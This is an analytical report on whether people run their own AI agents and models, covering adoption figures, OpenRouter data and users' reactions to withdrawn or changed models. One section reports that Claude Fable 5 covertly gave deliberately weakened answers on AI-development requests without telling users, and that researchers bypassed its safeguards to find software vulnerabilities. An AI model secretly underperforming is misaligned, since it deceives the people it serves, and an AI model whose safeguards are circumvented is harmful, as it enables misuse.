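Another approach is to avoid servers where possible. Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues observed in *Local-first software* (2019) that cloud apps make it easy to collaborate and to work on several devices, but take ownership away from users. If the service shuts down, the software stops working and people lose what they made with it. Local-first software is meant to offer the convenience of the cloud while leaving users in control. Ink & Switch, the research lab behind the idea, also wants such software to work offline, protect privacy and preserve users' work for the long term.

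In a local-first app, each device keeps a full copy of the data, so the software must combine changes without relying on a central server to determine the correct version. Kleppmann and colleagues proposed doing this with conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs. Suppose two people share a shopping list on their phones and both go offline. One adds milk and the other deletes bread. Each phone records the change with a unique label. When the phones reconnect, they exchange the changes each is missing and combine them using rules that give the same result whatever order the changes are applied in. Both lists then include milk but not bread.

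Many local-first products still use central servers for login, backup or synchronization, according to *Local-first software*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. In 2024 Kleppmann described the local-first ideals as a "gradient" rather than a strict checklist. A local-first approach would suit an agent's memory well, since a laptop and a phone could each hold a copy of the text files. It doesn't help with running the model, which needs a powerful machine.

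Marlinspike would accept companies running the servers, but he would use cryptography to limit how much users have to trust them. Signal, for example, can't read the messages its servers carry. Confidential inference would similarly hide a user's prompts from the company running the model, but the company could still raise the price or withdraw the model.

### What made people take on the work

Upkeep seems to have put people off more than purchase or installation. A one-click installer can start a WordPress site in minutes, but someone still has to update the site, and owners increasingly pay a host to do so. Home Assistant has grown with help from people paid to make it easier to use. The Open Home Foundation had 52 salaried staff in 2025, and its commercial partners sell ready-made hardware. The foundation credits its growth that year to making the software more approachable, though it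 offers no test of this.

People also did better hosting software themselves when it didn't depend on anyone else. A spreadsheet or a thermostat works without Google's approval and whether or not the neighbors have one. By contrast, a mail server is useless if other servers reject its messages, and a Mastodon account is dull if its owner's friends aren't there. In both cases, each person who stays with a big provider makes leaving less attractive for the rest.

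Price mattered most for the personal computer. Buyers needed a machine that was good enough for their work and that they could afford, even if it was less powerful than a shared computer. In email, price favored hosted services, since Google gives individuals a free mailbox and running a home server takes money and time.

Alarming events brought a rush of interest in self-hosting, but few of the people who left a provider began hosting the software themselves. Almost everyone who moved from Twitter to Mastodon joined a server that somebody else ran, and many bitcoin investors bought funds instead of holding the coins themselves. A scandal at an AI company might therefore send more users to its rivals than to local models.

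The six cases differ in too many ways to prove any of these explanations. Home Assistant users, for instance, may do the upkeep because they enjoy it. If so, making the upkeep easier would attract a different kind of user.

### Where an agent differs

Unlike a mail server, an agent can read its own error messages, install updates and restore a backup. Suppose upkeep takes two hours a month, worth $40 at $20 an hour. That is more than both the $16 to $30 a month suggested earlier as the value of control and the $20.63 that Zou's respondents put on privacy and freedom from advertising. If the agent cuts the work to 15 minutes, the cost drops to $5, well below both figures. This could change the result for people who run the agent software themselves but use a hosted model, though the savings wouldn't cover a $6,000 laptop.

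But the agent can't do all of this work safely. If a bad update stops it from starting, it can't fix itself, and the owner has to search forums for a fix. AI also makes maintenance cheaper for hosting companies, so they may lower their prices or offer more for the same money.

Network effects should be weaker for agents than for email or social media, because an agent can be useful even if nobody else the user knows has one. But an agent needs access to other companies' services. If booking sites and shops admit agents from a few big providers and block the rest, people who run their own will have the same trouble as the reader whose mail Google marks as spam. Kapoor and colleagues proposed rules against blocking outside agents, and these would matter more to self-hosters than a better installer.

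An agent also has more intimate data than a mail server, since it may see the user's mailbox, calendar and private worries together. That gives people a better reason to host it themselves. Still, email already contained love letters, medical results and bank statements, and most people left it with a provider. More sensitive data will probably increase the demand for control, but the history of email suggests that this alone won't lead most people to host their own agents.

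Aging is a bigger problem for agents than for most older technologies. A mail server from 2015 can still deliver a message, and Home Assistant doesn't get worse at turning on a lamp when competitors improve their products. A local model, however, falls behind newer models within months. Replacing it can be as easy as downloading a new file to the same laptop, but anyone who wants the best model must still rent it.

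People bought personal computers once a small machine could do the job they had in mind, even though larger computers remained more powerful. Local agents could spread in the same way for routine tasks such as sorting mail or moving appointments. Cheaper chips will also help hosts, so a home machine may never be the cheapest option, but it only has to be cheap enough for people who value control.

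Until then, WordPress is probably the better precedent for people who want control without much work. They could keep the agent's memory and instructions, rent a machine running an open-weight model, and move if the host disappoints them. A smaller group would run everything at home, as Home Assistant users do, often with one enthusiast maintaining it for the family. If agents develop this way, many more people will use open-source agent software than run a model themselves.

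## How many people run their own AI, and the reasons they give

Adoption figures from 2026 fit this expectation. A few million people seem to have used OpenClaw, and probably far fewer run a capable model at home. These estimates are rough because software on someone's own machine sends no usage data unless its makers build that in. Most published figures measure something related, such as downloads, rather than users.

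### What each count measures and misses

| Count | What it records | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of weights | How often people or programs fetched a model's files | Servers fetch the same files repeatedly, and one copy can serve thousands of people |
| Installations of Ollama or LM Studio, two programs for running local models | Copies of the program | Many sit unused, and Ollama now offers cloud models too |
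| Stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Accounts that bookmarked a project | A star takes one click and no installation |
| Traffic through a model marketplace | Tokens that pass through one company | All of it is hosted, so it misses local use entirely |
| Population surveys | What people remember using | Few respondents run local models, and the questions are usually about well-known services |

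The best download records come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers 851,000 models that account for 97.6% of all downloads there. In 2025, downloads of models with undisclosed training data overtook downloads of fully open-source models for the first time. So people want weights they can run, even if they can't see how the developer made them. But we can't tell from download records how many people run them, because a company that starts a hundred servers may download one model a hundred times, while a hobbyist may download it once and use it daily for a year.

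GitHub stars are also a poor measure of how many people run their own AI. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents and gathers adoption figures from other sources, reports that OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars in April 2026. The AI Corner quotes OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, as saying more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change in eight months. Those people had at least looked closely at the software, but most users of any program never contact its developers.

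### What American adults report using

In a March 2026 poll for Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. 31% had used ChatGPT, 21% Google Gemini, 11% Microsoft Copilot, 8% Meta AI, 5% Grok and 3% Claude. About half had used none.

The survey's list of AI services had no entry for a model on the respondent's own computer, so someone who used one could only choose "Other". The 2% who chose it would be about 5 million adults, but they include users of every hosted service missing from the list. The number who run their own model could also be higher than that, since a person who runs Qwen at home may not think of it as an AI service.

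The latest poll has the same problem. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes an October survey of 2,015 adults that began by defining "AI service" as consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Anyone who took that definition literally would not have reported using a local model.

Even a poll that asked directly would give only a rough estimate. If 0.5% of adults used a local model, a poll of 2,000 people would reach about ten of them, and from that result the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.8%. Careless answers could easily outnumber those ten. In March, 1% of respondents said their employer or school paid for a subscription to Clarity AI, which appears to be a made-up service included to catch people who weren't paying attention.

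The March poll shows that few people have a strong reason to run their own AI. On their busiest day of the week, 62% of AI users did only one or two quick tasks, and 6% used AI heavily. The $6,000 laptop in the earlier example had to generate output for 46 minutes a day to compete with the price of frontier models, so on cost alone it could suit only some of that 6%. Few people pay for AI at all, with 4% of adults paying for a ChatGPT subscription themselves and 3% paying for Gemini. Only 9% of AI users, or about one adult in 22, had ever used an AI agent, meaning a system that completes tasks autonomously.

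### Open-weight models that people rent

People who use open-weight models through OpenRouter can change hosts easily, but they still send their prompts to a company's machines. The popularity of these models therefore doesn't show that users are running their own AI, though people often cite it as evidence that users are taking control.

OpenRouter's records are still the largest public source of data on which models people choose when they can easily switch. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. Three of the five researchers work for OpenRouter. The team saw which model handled each request and the request's length, but not its text.

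Open-weight models handled about a third of tokens by late 2025. Chinese models accounted for much of the growth, rising from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Use jumped when developers released strong new models and stayed high afterwards, so people weren't just trying them out.

More than half of the tokens processed by open-weight models were for roleplay, which includes interactive stories, games and adult content. Programming came second, with 15–20%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models are popular for roleplay because they often have weaker content filters. Closed models' share of roleplay traffic fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% in the autumn. Many people who want fewer refusals are evidently content to use a model that runs on someone else's computer.

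The figures on use come from an automatic classifier run on about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who agreed to this in exchange for a discount. They therefore leave out people who turned down the discount to keep their prompts private, the customers most likely to care about control. Aubakirova and colleagues also point out that people most often host small models themselves. The share of small models on OpenRouter fell, but their total use may have grown through self-hosting, which OpenRouter's data doesn't cover.

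Open models' market share among the ten largest labs on OpenRouter rose from 40% in March 2026 to 60% in mid-June, according to the tracker *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026). Tunguz put the open-weight share at 69.1% in June, counting only traffic that could be assigned to a named model. By September, the seven most-used models on OpenRouter all had open weights, according to NeuronFeed.

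This is a big change in a small and unusual market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter carries only 1–2% of the world's tokens and notes that it attracts people who favor open models. Token counts also overstate the number of people who use cheap models, because an agent that works all night can use as many tokens as thousands of people asking for recipes.

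### Why open models earn so little

Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, reports that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. The usage figure seems to come from OpenRouter, so it probably exaggerates open models' share of the whole market. If both figures are right, closed models earn about 12 times as much per token (96/67 divided by 4/33). That agrees with Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which puts the price of premium companies' tokens at 10 to 30 times that of cheaper ones.

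Much of the revenue gap therefore comes from low prices, and open models could handle most of the tokens and still earn very little. This doesn't explain why so many customers still pay 12 times as much.

One reason people choose closed models is that they are more reliable on long jobs. In *Mozilla Report*, Carey writes that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of agents, while the best open model scored 67.9%. The open model failed almost twice as often. If a programmer loses half an hour to each failure, saving a few dollars on tokens isn't worth it.

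Customers also seem to care little about price. According to BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, the OpenRouter study found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But the study compared different models, and expensive models tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price. A company that cut the price of one model by 10% might see use rise by more than that.

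Running the models is a further obstacle for businesses. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey, carried out with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those who used open models had them in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. The open-model users complained about deployment, maintenance and infrastructure costs, and rarely about the quality of the models.

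That last result is consistent with the Terminal-Bench scores, because developers who found open models too weak had probably stopped using them and so weren't asked about their problems. The survey doesn't separate developers who ran a model themselves from those who rented one, but the complaints are the same ones that led people to stop running their own mail servers. If professional developers struggle to keep a model running, most people at home will find it at least as hard.

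### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw is the best case for studying self-run agents because it became popular with people beyond the usual hobbyists. It was released in November 2025 and took off in late January 2026. In mid-February, TechCentral.ie's *OpenClaw creator announces move to OpenAI* (2026) estimated that it had been downloaded 2.3 million times in the previous month.

The demand reached computer shops too. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that Mac Minis had sold out in many places, and SecureMolt's *How One Developer Made AI Agents Go Viral* described empty shelves at Best Buy. Neither gives sales figures, so we don't know how many people bought a computer for their agent. An ordinary Mac Mini has far less memory than the machines OpenClaw's maintainers recommend for running a good model, so most buyers probably ran the model elsewhere and wanted a cheap computer that could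 stay on all night and keep the agent away from their main machine.

Interest was especially strong in China. *OpenClaw Foundation*, a set of notes on a talk Steinberger gave in April, records that the Chinese user base was larger than that of any other continent. According to Panto, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu offered one-click deployment of OpenClaw, and by March people were queuing outside technology companies' campuses for free installation. The queues suggest that many people wanted an agent but couldn't or wouldn't set one up alone. The one-click versions ran on the cloud companies' machines, so their users resemble WordPress owners who rent space from a host.

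Some people who use OpenClaw don't run it themselves. In February the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi Claw, a version that runs in a web browser with Moonshot's own model and, as Parameter notes, needs no local installation. Its users get OpenClaw's features through a hosted assistant.

Steinberger joined OpenAI the same month. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on server costs. In a post announcing the move, he wrote that he next wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use", implying that OpenClaw was not that easy to use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and that OpenAI would keep supporting it (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

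By July the OpenClaw Foundation was an American nonprofit with full-time staff. It names the University of Michigan as its largest donor, and Tencent supplies full-time maintainers. The foundation also says OpenClaw's technology powers Microsoft Scout, a line of always-on agents for businesses. Scout could eventually bring OpenClaw's code to more people than OpenClaw has, but they would be using a Microsoft product under Microsoft's rules.

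Adoption figures from this period are hard to reconcile. *ASTELD* gives more than 3 million monthly users and 500,000 running copies in April. It lists about the same number of copies visible from the open internet, so the 500,000 probably comes from internet scans. These scans miss most computers behind a home router, including nearly every Mac Mini kept at home, and may count abandoned copies on rented servers.

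The OpenClaw Foundation gives a much larger number, "4.5 million new claws being born every week". If each one were a new user, OpenClaw would gain more than 19 million users a month, over six times the total that *ASTELD* gives for April. The foundation doesn't define a "claw", and its number most likely includes repeat installations and copies that other software creates automatically, such as temporary ones for testing.

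Many who tried OpenClaw may not have got far with it. *ASTELD* counts about 2 million installations of skills, the add-ons that teach an agent new tasks, which is fewer than one per monthly user. Some people write their own skills or use only those that come with the software, but a typical committed user would surely have added a few. Users also spent almost nothing on products and services from the 180 or so startups built around OpenClaw, which together earned $320,000 a month, or roughly 11 cents per user.

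Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reported at the end of August that public interest in OpenClaw had dropped substantially since March, citing Google searches. Searches are a poor measure of use, because people with a working agent have little reason to look it up. The project has also changed direction. Version 2.0 adds shared sessions, permissions for different roles and audit records, which matter much more to an employer than to someone running an agent at home.

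### Which models OpenClaw users choose

Indirect evidence suggests that most OpenClaw users rent a model rather than run their own, though there is no good public breakdown. Users who run their own model are much closer to owning an agent outright.

*Agents Unleashed* lists Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B as OpenClaw's default models in early 2026. Many people keep the default, and those who started with Claude would have needed a reason to switch. Claude was popular enough with OpenClaw users that in April Anthropic stopped letting them run their agents on ordinary Claude subscriptions, a change recorded in *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*.

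*RealClawBench* (2026), a test built from real OpenClaw sessions, helps explain why people rent AI models instead of running their own. It reduced 76,155 sessions in which agents had used tools to 281 tasks with a similar mix of work. The two cheapest of the 14 models tested, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, are open-weight models that a well-equipped enthusiast can run at home. They cost $1.35 and $2.04 for the whole set of tasks but scored more than 20 points below the best models. Some mid-priced models did well for their cost, so a user can save money by renting one of those without settling for a much weaker agent.

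The test dates from June, before the release of Qwen 3.8 27B, which would probably narrow the gap. Its tasks came from developers, so a person who only wants an agent to sort email may lose less than 20 points by running the model at home.

China may be an exception to the preference for closed models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the cloud companies that offer OpenClaw with one click also sell their own models. A large share of Chinese users may therefore rent open-weight models that run on somebody else's machines.

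### What enthusiasts say about running models

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of why people run their own models, which usage counts can't explain. It covers r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, then selected the posts with the most comments from the 23 most relevant topics. One researcher read this sample and grouped members' views into themes.

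Lee and colleagues describe their sample in two ways, as 134 posts with 2,270 comments and as 124 posts with 14,813 comments. The difference matters little because they didn't count how many people held each view, so their study can show which reasons come up but not which is most common. They also chose the busiest threads, which probably favored subjects that people like to argue about.

Members wanted reliability. One got wildly different answers to the same prompt, and another complained that a provider had changed its model without warning and broken their workflow. Model weights stored on a user's own disk don't change unless the user replaces them.

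They also wanted privacy. One didn't want to send code and personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data", and another used language models in therapy and had to protect patients' confidentiality. The therapist had the stronger reason to use a local model, because a professional duty is harder to set aside than a general dislike of data collection.

Members who liked to experiment gave cost as a reason, since they could try things all day without usage fees once they had bought the hardware. Others disliked hosted models' refusals, and one compared a model with strict safety filters to "a dull knife that can't cut". These members used modified models with fewer restrictions for horror stories and erotic roleplay.

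Only some of these motives count as insisting on control. People who accept a weaker model to keep patients' information private are insisting on it, but people who run a model at home because experiments are cheaper there are not. People who want fewer refusals fall somewhere in between. They could rent a less restricted model, as many OpenRouter customers do, but the host might later tighten its rules.

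The forum's members acknowledged the drawbacks. Setup involved scattered code repositories and complicated instructions, and one member asked why running a model should be any harder than running Firefox. Open models lagged behind closed ones in general ability, and some members found them noticeably worse in languages other than English. Many members put up with these problems partly because they enjoyed the work. For example, when one person released a promising small model but couldn't afford to train larger versions, others donated the computing power.

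### Two users' sums

Members of r/LocalLLaMA also disagreed about whether running a model at home saves money. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted provider. Another worked out that a computer with Apple's M4 chip would have to run at its limit for six years before the savings on OpenAI's fees covered its price.

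Both could be right. The first figure excludes the price of the hardware and is for a large batch of text. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, $20 would run a 400-watt graphics card for about two weeks. To process 8 billion tokens in that time, the card would have to handle about 6,700 a second, well over a hundred times the speed of the $4,000 machine in the earlier example. That is possible with a small model that processes many texts at once, especially if it reads much more than it writes.

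The second calculation includes the price of the hardware. If the owner used the machine for a tenth of each day, recovering that price would take 60 years. The first user, saving $380 per job, would recover the price of a $4,000 machine after 11 such jobs, but few people have even one job that large. Most people who use AI for ordinary chat should expect a result much closer to the Apple owner's.

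The discussions end in January 2025, so neither calculation reflects current prices or models. Laptop-sized models have become much better since then, which should have weakened the complaint about ability more than the complaint about setup. The people Lee and colleagues studied had sought out a forum about local models. Their reasons are a good guide to what might persuade others, but the public probably cares less about all of them.

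### How common each arrangement is

Between 2 and 5 million people worldwide may run their own agent in a typical month. This rough estimate starts from *ASTELD*'s figure of 3 million monthly OpenClaw users. The number could be lower because some of those users had fully hosted versions and interest has cooled, or higher because other people run different agent software.

The split between models is more of a guess. If 10–40% of these people rent an open-weight model and 2–5% run everything locally, the numbers are as follows.

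| Arrangement | Rough number of people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fully hosted assistant | More than 1 billion | High |
| Self-run agent, hosted model | 1–4 million | Low |
| Self-run agent, rented open-weight model | 0.2–2 million | Very low |
| Fully local agent | 40,000–250,000 | Very low |

The highest total for self-run agents, 5 million, is only a seventh of the 35 million people who use OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Codex each week. The real gap is probably wider, because the estimate for self-run agents is monthly and a weekly count would be lower.

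More people probably chat with a local model without giving it an agent's tools, but neither the Ipsos poll nor Zufferey and colleagues' screening survey, whose figures are implausibly high, provides a reliable estimate of how many.

The smallest group in the table is the clearest evidence that anyone insists on owning the whole agent. Its members buy expensive hardware and accept worse results on many tasks, when they could rent a better model in minutes. Some of them would do this as a hobby even if they didn't insist on ownership. The millions who run OpenClaw with a rented model have made much smaller sacrifices.

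## What users did when a provider changed or withdrew a model

Between 2023 and 2026, several companies withdrew or changed hosted AI services that people relied on, sometimes within hours. Each time, users could wait for the old service to come back, move to another hosted one, or start running their own AI. If many people had been close to wanting their own AI, some of them would likely have started running it then.

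The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organization that gets worse ("exit") and complaining in the hope of change ("voice"). AI users have complained loudly. Some have left, but nearly all the departures anyone has measured were to other hosted services.

### Fable 5's first four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within hours, AI researchers were angry about a paragraph in its 319-page technical documentation, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). When Fable detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. When Fable received risky questions about biology or hacking, it instead passed them to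 a weaker model and displayed a notice.

The hidden limit resembled the shopping agent's secret favoring of certain sellers, because a researcher who got a poor answer from Fable couldn't tell whether the limit had caused it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access this way. The next day Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. The critics got this concession without leaving, so we can't tell how many would have left without it. They knew about the limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

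A separate dispute arose because Anthropic kept Fable users' prompts and outputs for 30 days so it could investigate misuse. According to dsebastien's blog post *The US Government Banned Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Microsoft responded by removing Fable from a list of models its employees could use, while still selling it to customers. Microsoft could easily have run an open-weight model for its staff instead, but they already had other hosted models on the list.

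### The export-control order

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

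The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Users had a few hours' warning at most. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable the word "hi" about once a minute. Fable replied until 9:59 p.m., when the script got an error message recommending Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model. A self-run agent that relied on Fable would have failed at about the same time, unless its owner had set up a backup model.

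For most customers, the easiest replacement was another Claude model they already used. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports on a gateway that routes requests from businesses' software to many models. After four days, Fable was getting only 22 requests on the gateway for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that called Fable and disable or reroute it. It also warned that contracts or internal rules might require a review before companies switched models.

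Others saw an argument for owning the weights. dsebastien pointed out that nobody can recall weights that users host themselves, and advised people to run what they could locally and make sure they could replace any closed model they used. Analysts quoted in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) expected the order to increase demand for Chinese open-weight models, particularly from governments that feared losing access to American models.

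The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. The restored version had a stricter filter that also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

### Did the suspension increase the use of open-weight models?

Use of open-weight models grew rapidly in June, but no published data shows how much of that growth the suspension caused. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the figure at the end of May. The article attributes the growth partly to fear of sudden suspensions and partly to price. Its main example concerns price. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had moved much of its AI use to GLM and Kimi, which helped cut its AI spending nearly in half. Gordon notes that Chinese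 models already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) makes the most detailed case that the suspension drove users away. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7% in the week it launched Fable to 17.6% two weeks later, while GLM's share rose from zero to 6.7%. Both changes were smaller than these figures suggest. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% in the week before Fable came out. GLM hadn't started from zero, because the same analysis shows an older version, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total.

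The daily figures also fit the launch of a cheap new model better than the loss of Fable. In the three days after developers lost Fable, GLM-5.1 processed only 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, although its traffic should have risen immediately if they were replacing Fable with open models. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on June 16, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and the new version soon took over. Two of the three slow days fell on a weekend, and some developers may have needed time to choose a replacement, which could explain some of the delay.

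Use of open-weight models also kept growing after Fable returned. On Vercel's gateway, their share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Fable's daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Vercel concludes that "the customers were different", though the first users may not have abandoned Fable. They had only four days to try it in June, while newcomers had all of July, so newcomers could outnumber them even if most of the first users came back and used it less.

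Spending records show no large-scale departure of businesses from Anthropic. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, by the payments company Ramp, tracks purchases by American businesses and reports that the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%. Only 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI paid for platforms that serve open-weight and other models, up from 4.5% in January, and 93.2% of the businesses paying for those platforms also paid Anthropic. These figures could miss a partial shift, because a company that halved its use of Claude would still count as a customer. A news article reposted in the Link mailing list's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, but later recovered.

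All these sources measure rented models, so local use may have risen too, but nobody has shown that it did.

A few companies took control of a model that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to an in-house model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and that the legal technology company Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters cited lower costs and Harvey said its model beat Fable 5 at complex legal work, so neither company was insisting on ownership.

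### The quarrel over paid credits

Fable's return started a dispute about price. Anthropic let subscribers use up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable until July 7, after which they would have to buy credits. Credits were priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Half a million words of output could cost a subscriber on the $20 plan more than their monthly fee.

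After complaints, Anthropic extended access to Fable until July 12 and then until July 19. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Anthropic made Fable a permanent part of its $100 and $200 plans from July 20. People on the $20 plan got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by the token. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* notes that limits on the more expensive plans fell by a third the same day, when a temporary bonus ended.

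This looked like hold-up, because the terms got worse after people had come to rely on the model. But Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, and competition limited what it could charge. Willison credits Anthropic's change of plan mainly to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $200 a month for a subscription that left out Anthropic's best model when OpenAI's included its own. He also gives some credit to Kimi K3, which has open weights but is so large that most people would have to rent it.

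Many businesses decided they could do without the best model. Fable made up only 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic in the month or so after it returned, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. People who will settle for a slightly weaker model might also use open-weight models, but most of these customers chose a cheaper Claude.

### GPT-4o and the campaign to keep it

People who want a particular model for its personality have a harder time replacing it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within days. In February 2026, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice.

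*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the first protest. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% they said their work depended on it. One user had relied on it as a partner in a creative business and called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Many objected to losing the choice of model, whatever they thought of GPT-5, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

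Users made the same demand in other languages. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again. These users wanted OpenAI to keep running GPT-4o, which would have cost them nothing beyond their subscription.

The campaign continued long after the first burst of anger. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. By then, users were also complaining that ChatGPT sometimes switched models in the middle of sensitive conversations, even when they had selected GPT-4o. Wu found that users were asking for access and also making demands about how companies should manage and retire models.

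Neither study can show how common these feelings were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and both researchers searched for a hashtag that only people who cared about the issue would use. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that may have been several hundred thousand people. The share would probably have been higher if free users had been able to choose it too.

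The protesters couldn't host GPT-4o themselves because OpenAI never released its weights. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the latest version from its service for developers in February 2026 but still listed a fixed version from November 2024. People running their own agent software, such as OpenClaw, could still connect it to that version and keep their text files, though the model might not sound like the GPT-4o they remembered.

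### Replika, Soulmate and Character.AI

A similar conflict occurred in February 2023, when the company behind Replika, the AI companion app, removed erotic roleplay without warning. Many users said their companions had become cold or had effectively died. In late March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examines how users reacted to the update. Posts on Replika's Reddit forum became more negative afterward, and more of them concerned mental health. The researchers explain this as "identity discontinuity." Users felt the companion was no longer the same individual, so they mourned the old one and valued the new one less. In the researchers' surveys, users reported feeling closer to their Replika than to their best human friend.

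Some of these users moved to Soulmate, another hosted companion app, which shut down in September 2023. Lai summarizes research by Jaime Banks, who found that some Soulmate users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. Those who saw the companion as a persona they could carry elsewhere were able to do this, while others felt it belonged to the app and had died. A file like OpenClaw's SOUL.md would help only the first group.

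Character.AI's service continued, but its users faced a change of owner. The company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of young users. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes officials' objections to selling users' conversations. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said when it announced the result that the service will keep running and the buyer will receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

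Nobody has published figures on how many adults deleted their accounts or moved elsewhere. Those who stayed will probably notice little difference in the app, but a company they didn't choose will hold some of their most private conversations. This is a stronger reason than a price change to keep an agent's memory at home, because users can't take back the buyer's copies of their chats.

### Subscriptions that no longer cover outside agents

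OpenClaw users had a dispute with Anthropic in April 2026, when the company stopped letting them run their agents on ordinary Claude subscriptions. They could still use Claude but had to pay by the token. In June, Anthropic also moved its own toolkit for building agents to metered billing, according to Raj (2026) in *This Week in AI Dev*.

A fixed monthly fee works for a provider when most subscribers stop after an hour, but an agent can run all night. Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens a day and writes 100,000. At Fable's prices, the input costs $20 a day and the output $5, or about $750 over 30 days. That is nearly four times the price of the $200 plan, though discounts for repeated input would lower the total. Subscribers to the top plan therefore lost a large subsidy.

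They still had everything else on their own machines, so they could change the model setting and carry on with a rival's model or a rented open-weight one. There is no public count of how many did so, how many paid Anthropic's prices and how many gave up on their agent. But leaving was far easier for them than for a Replika user, as economic theory predicts for people who keep their agent's memory themselves.

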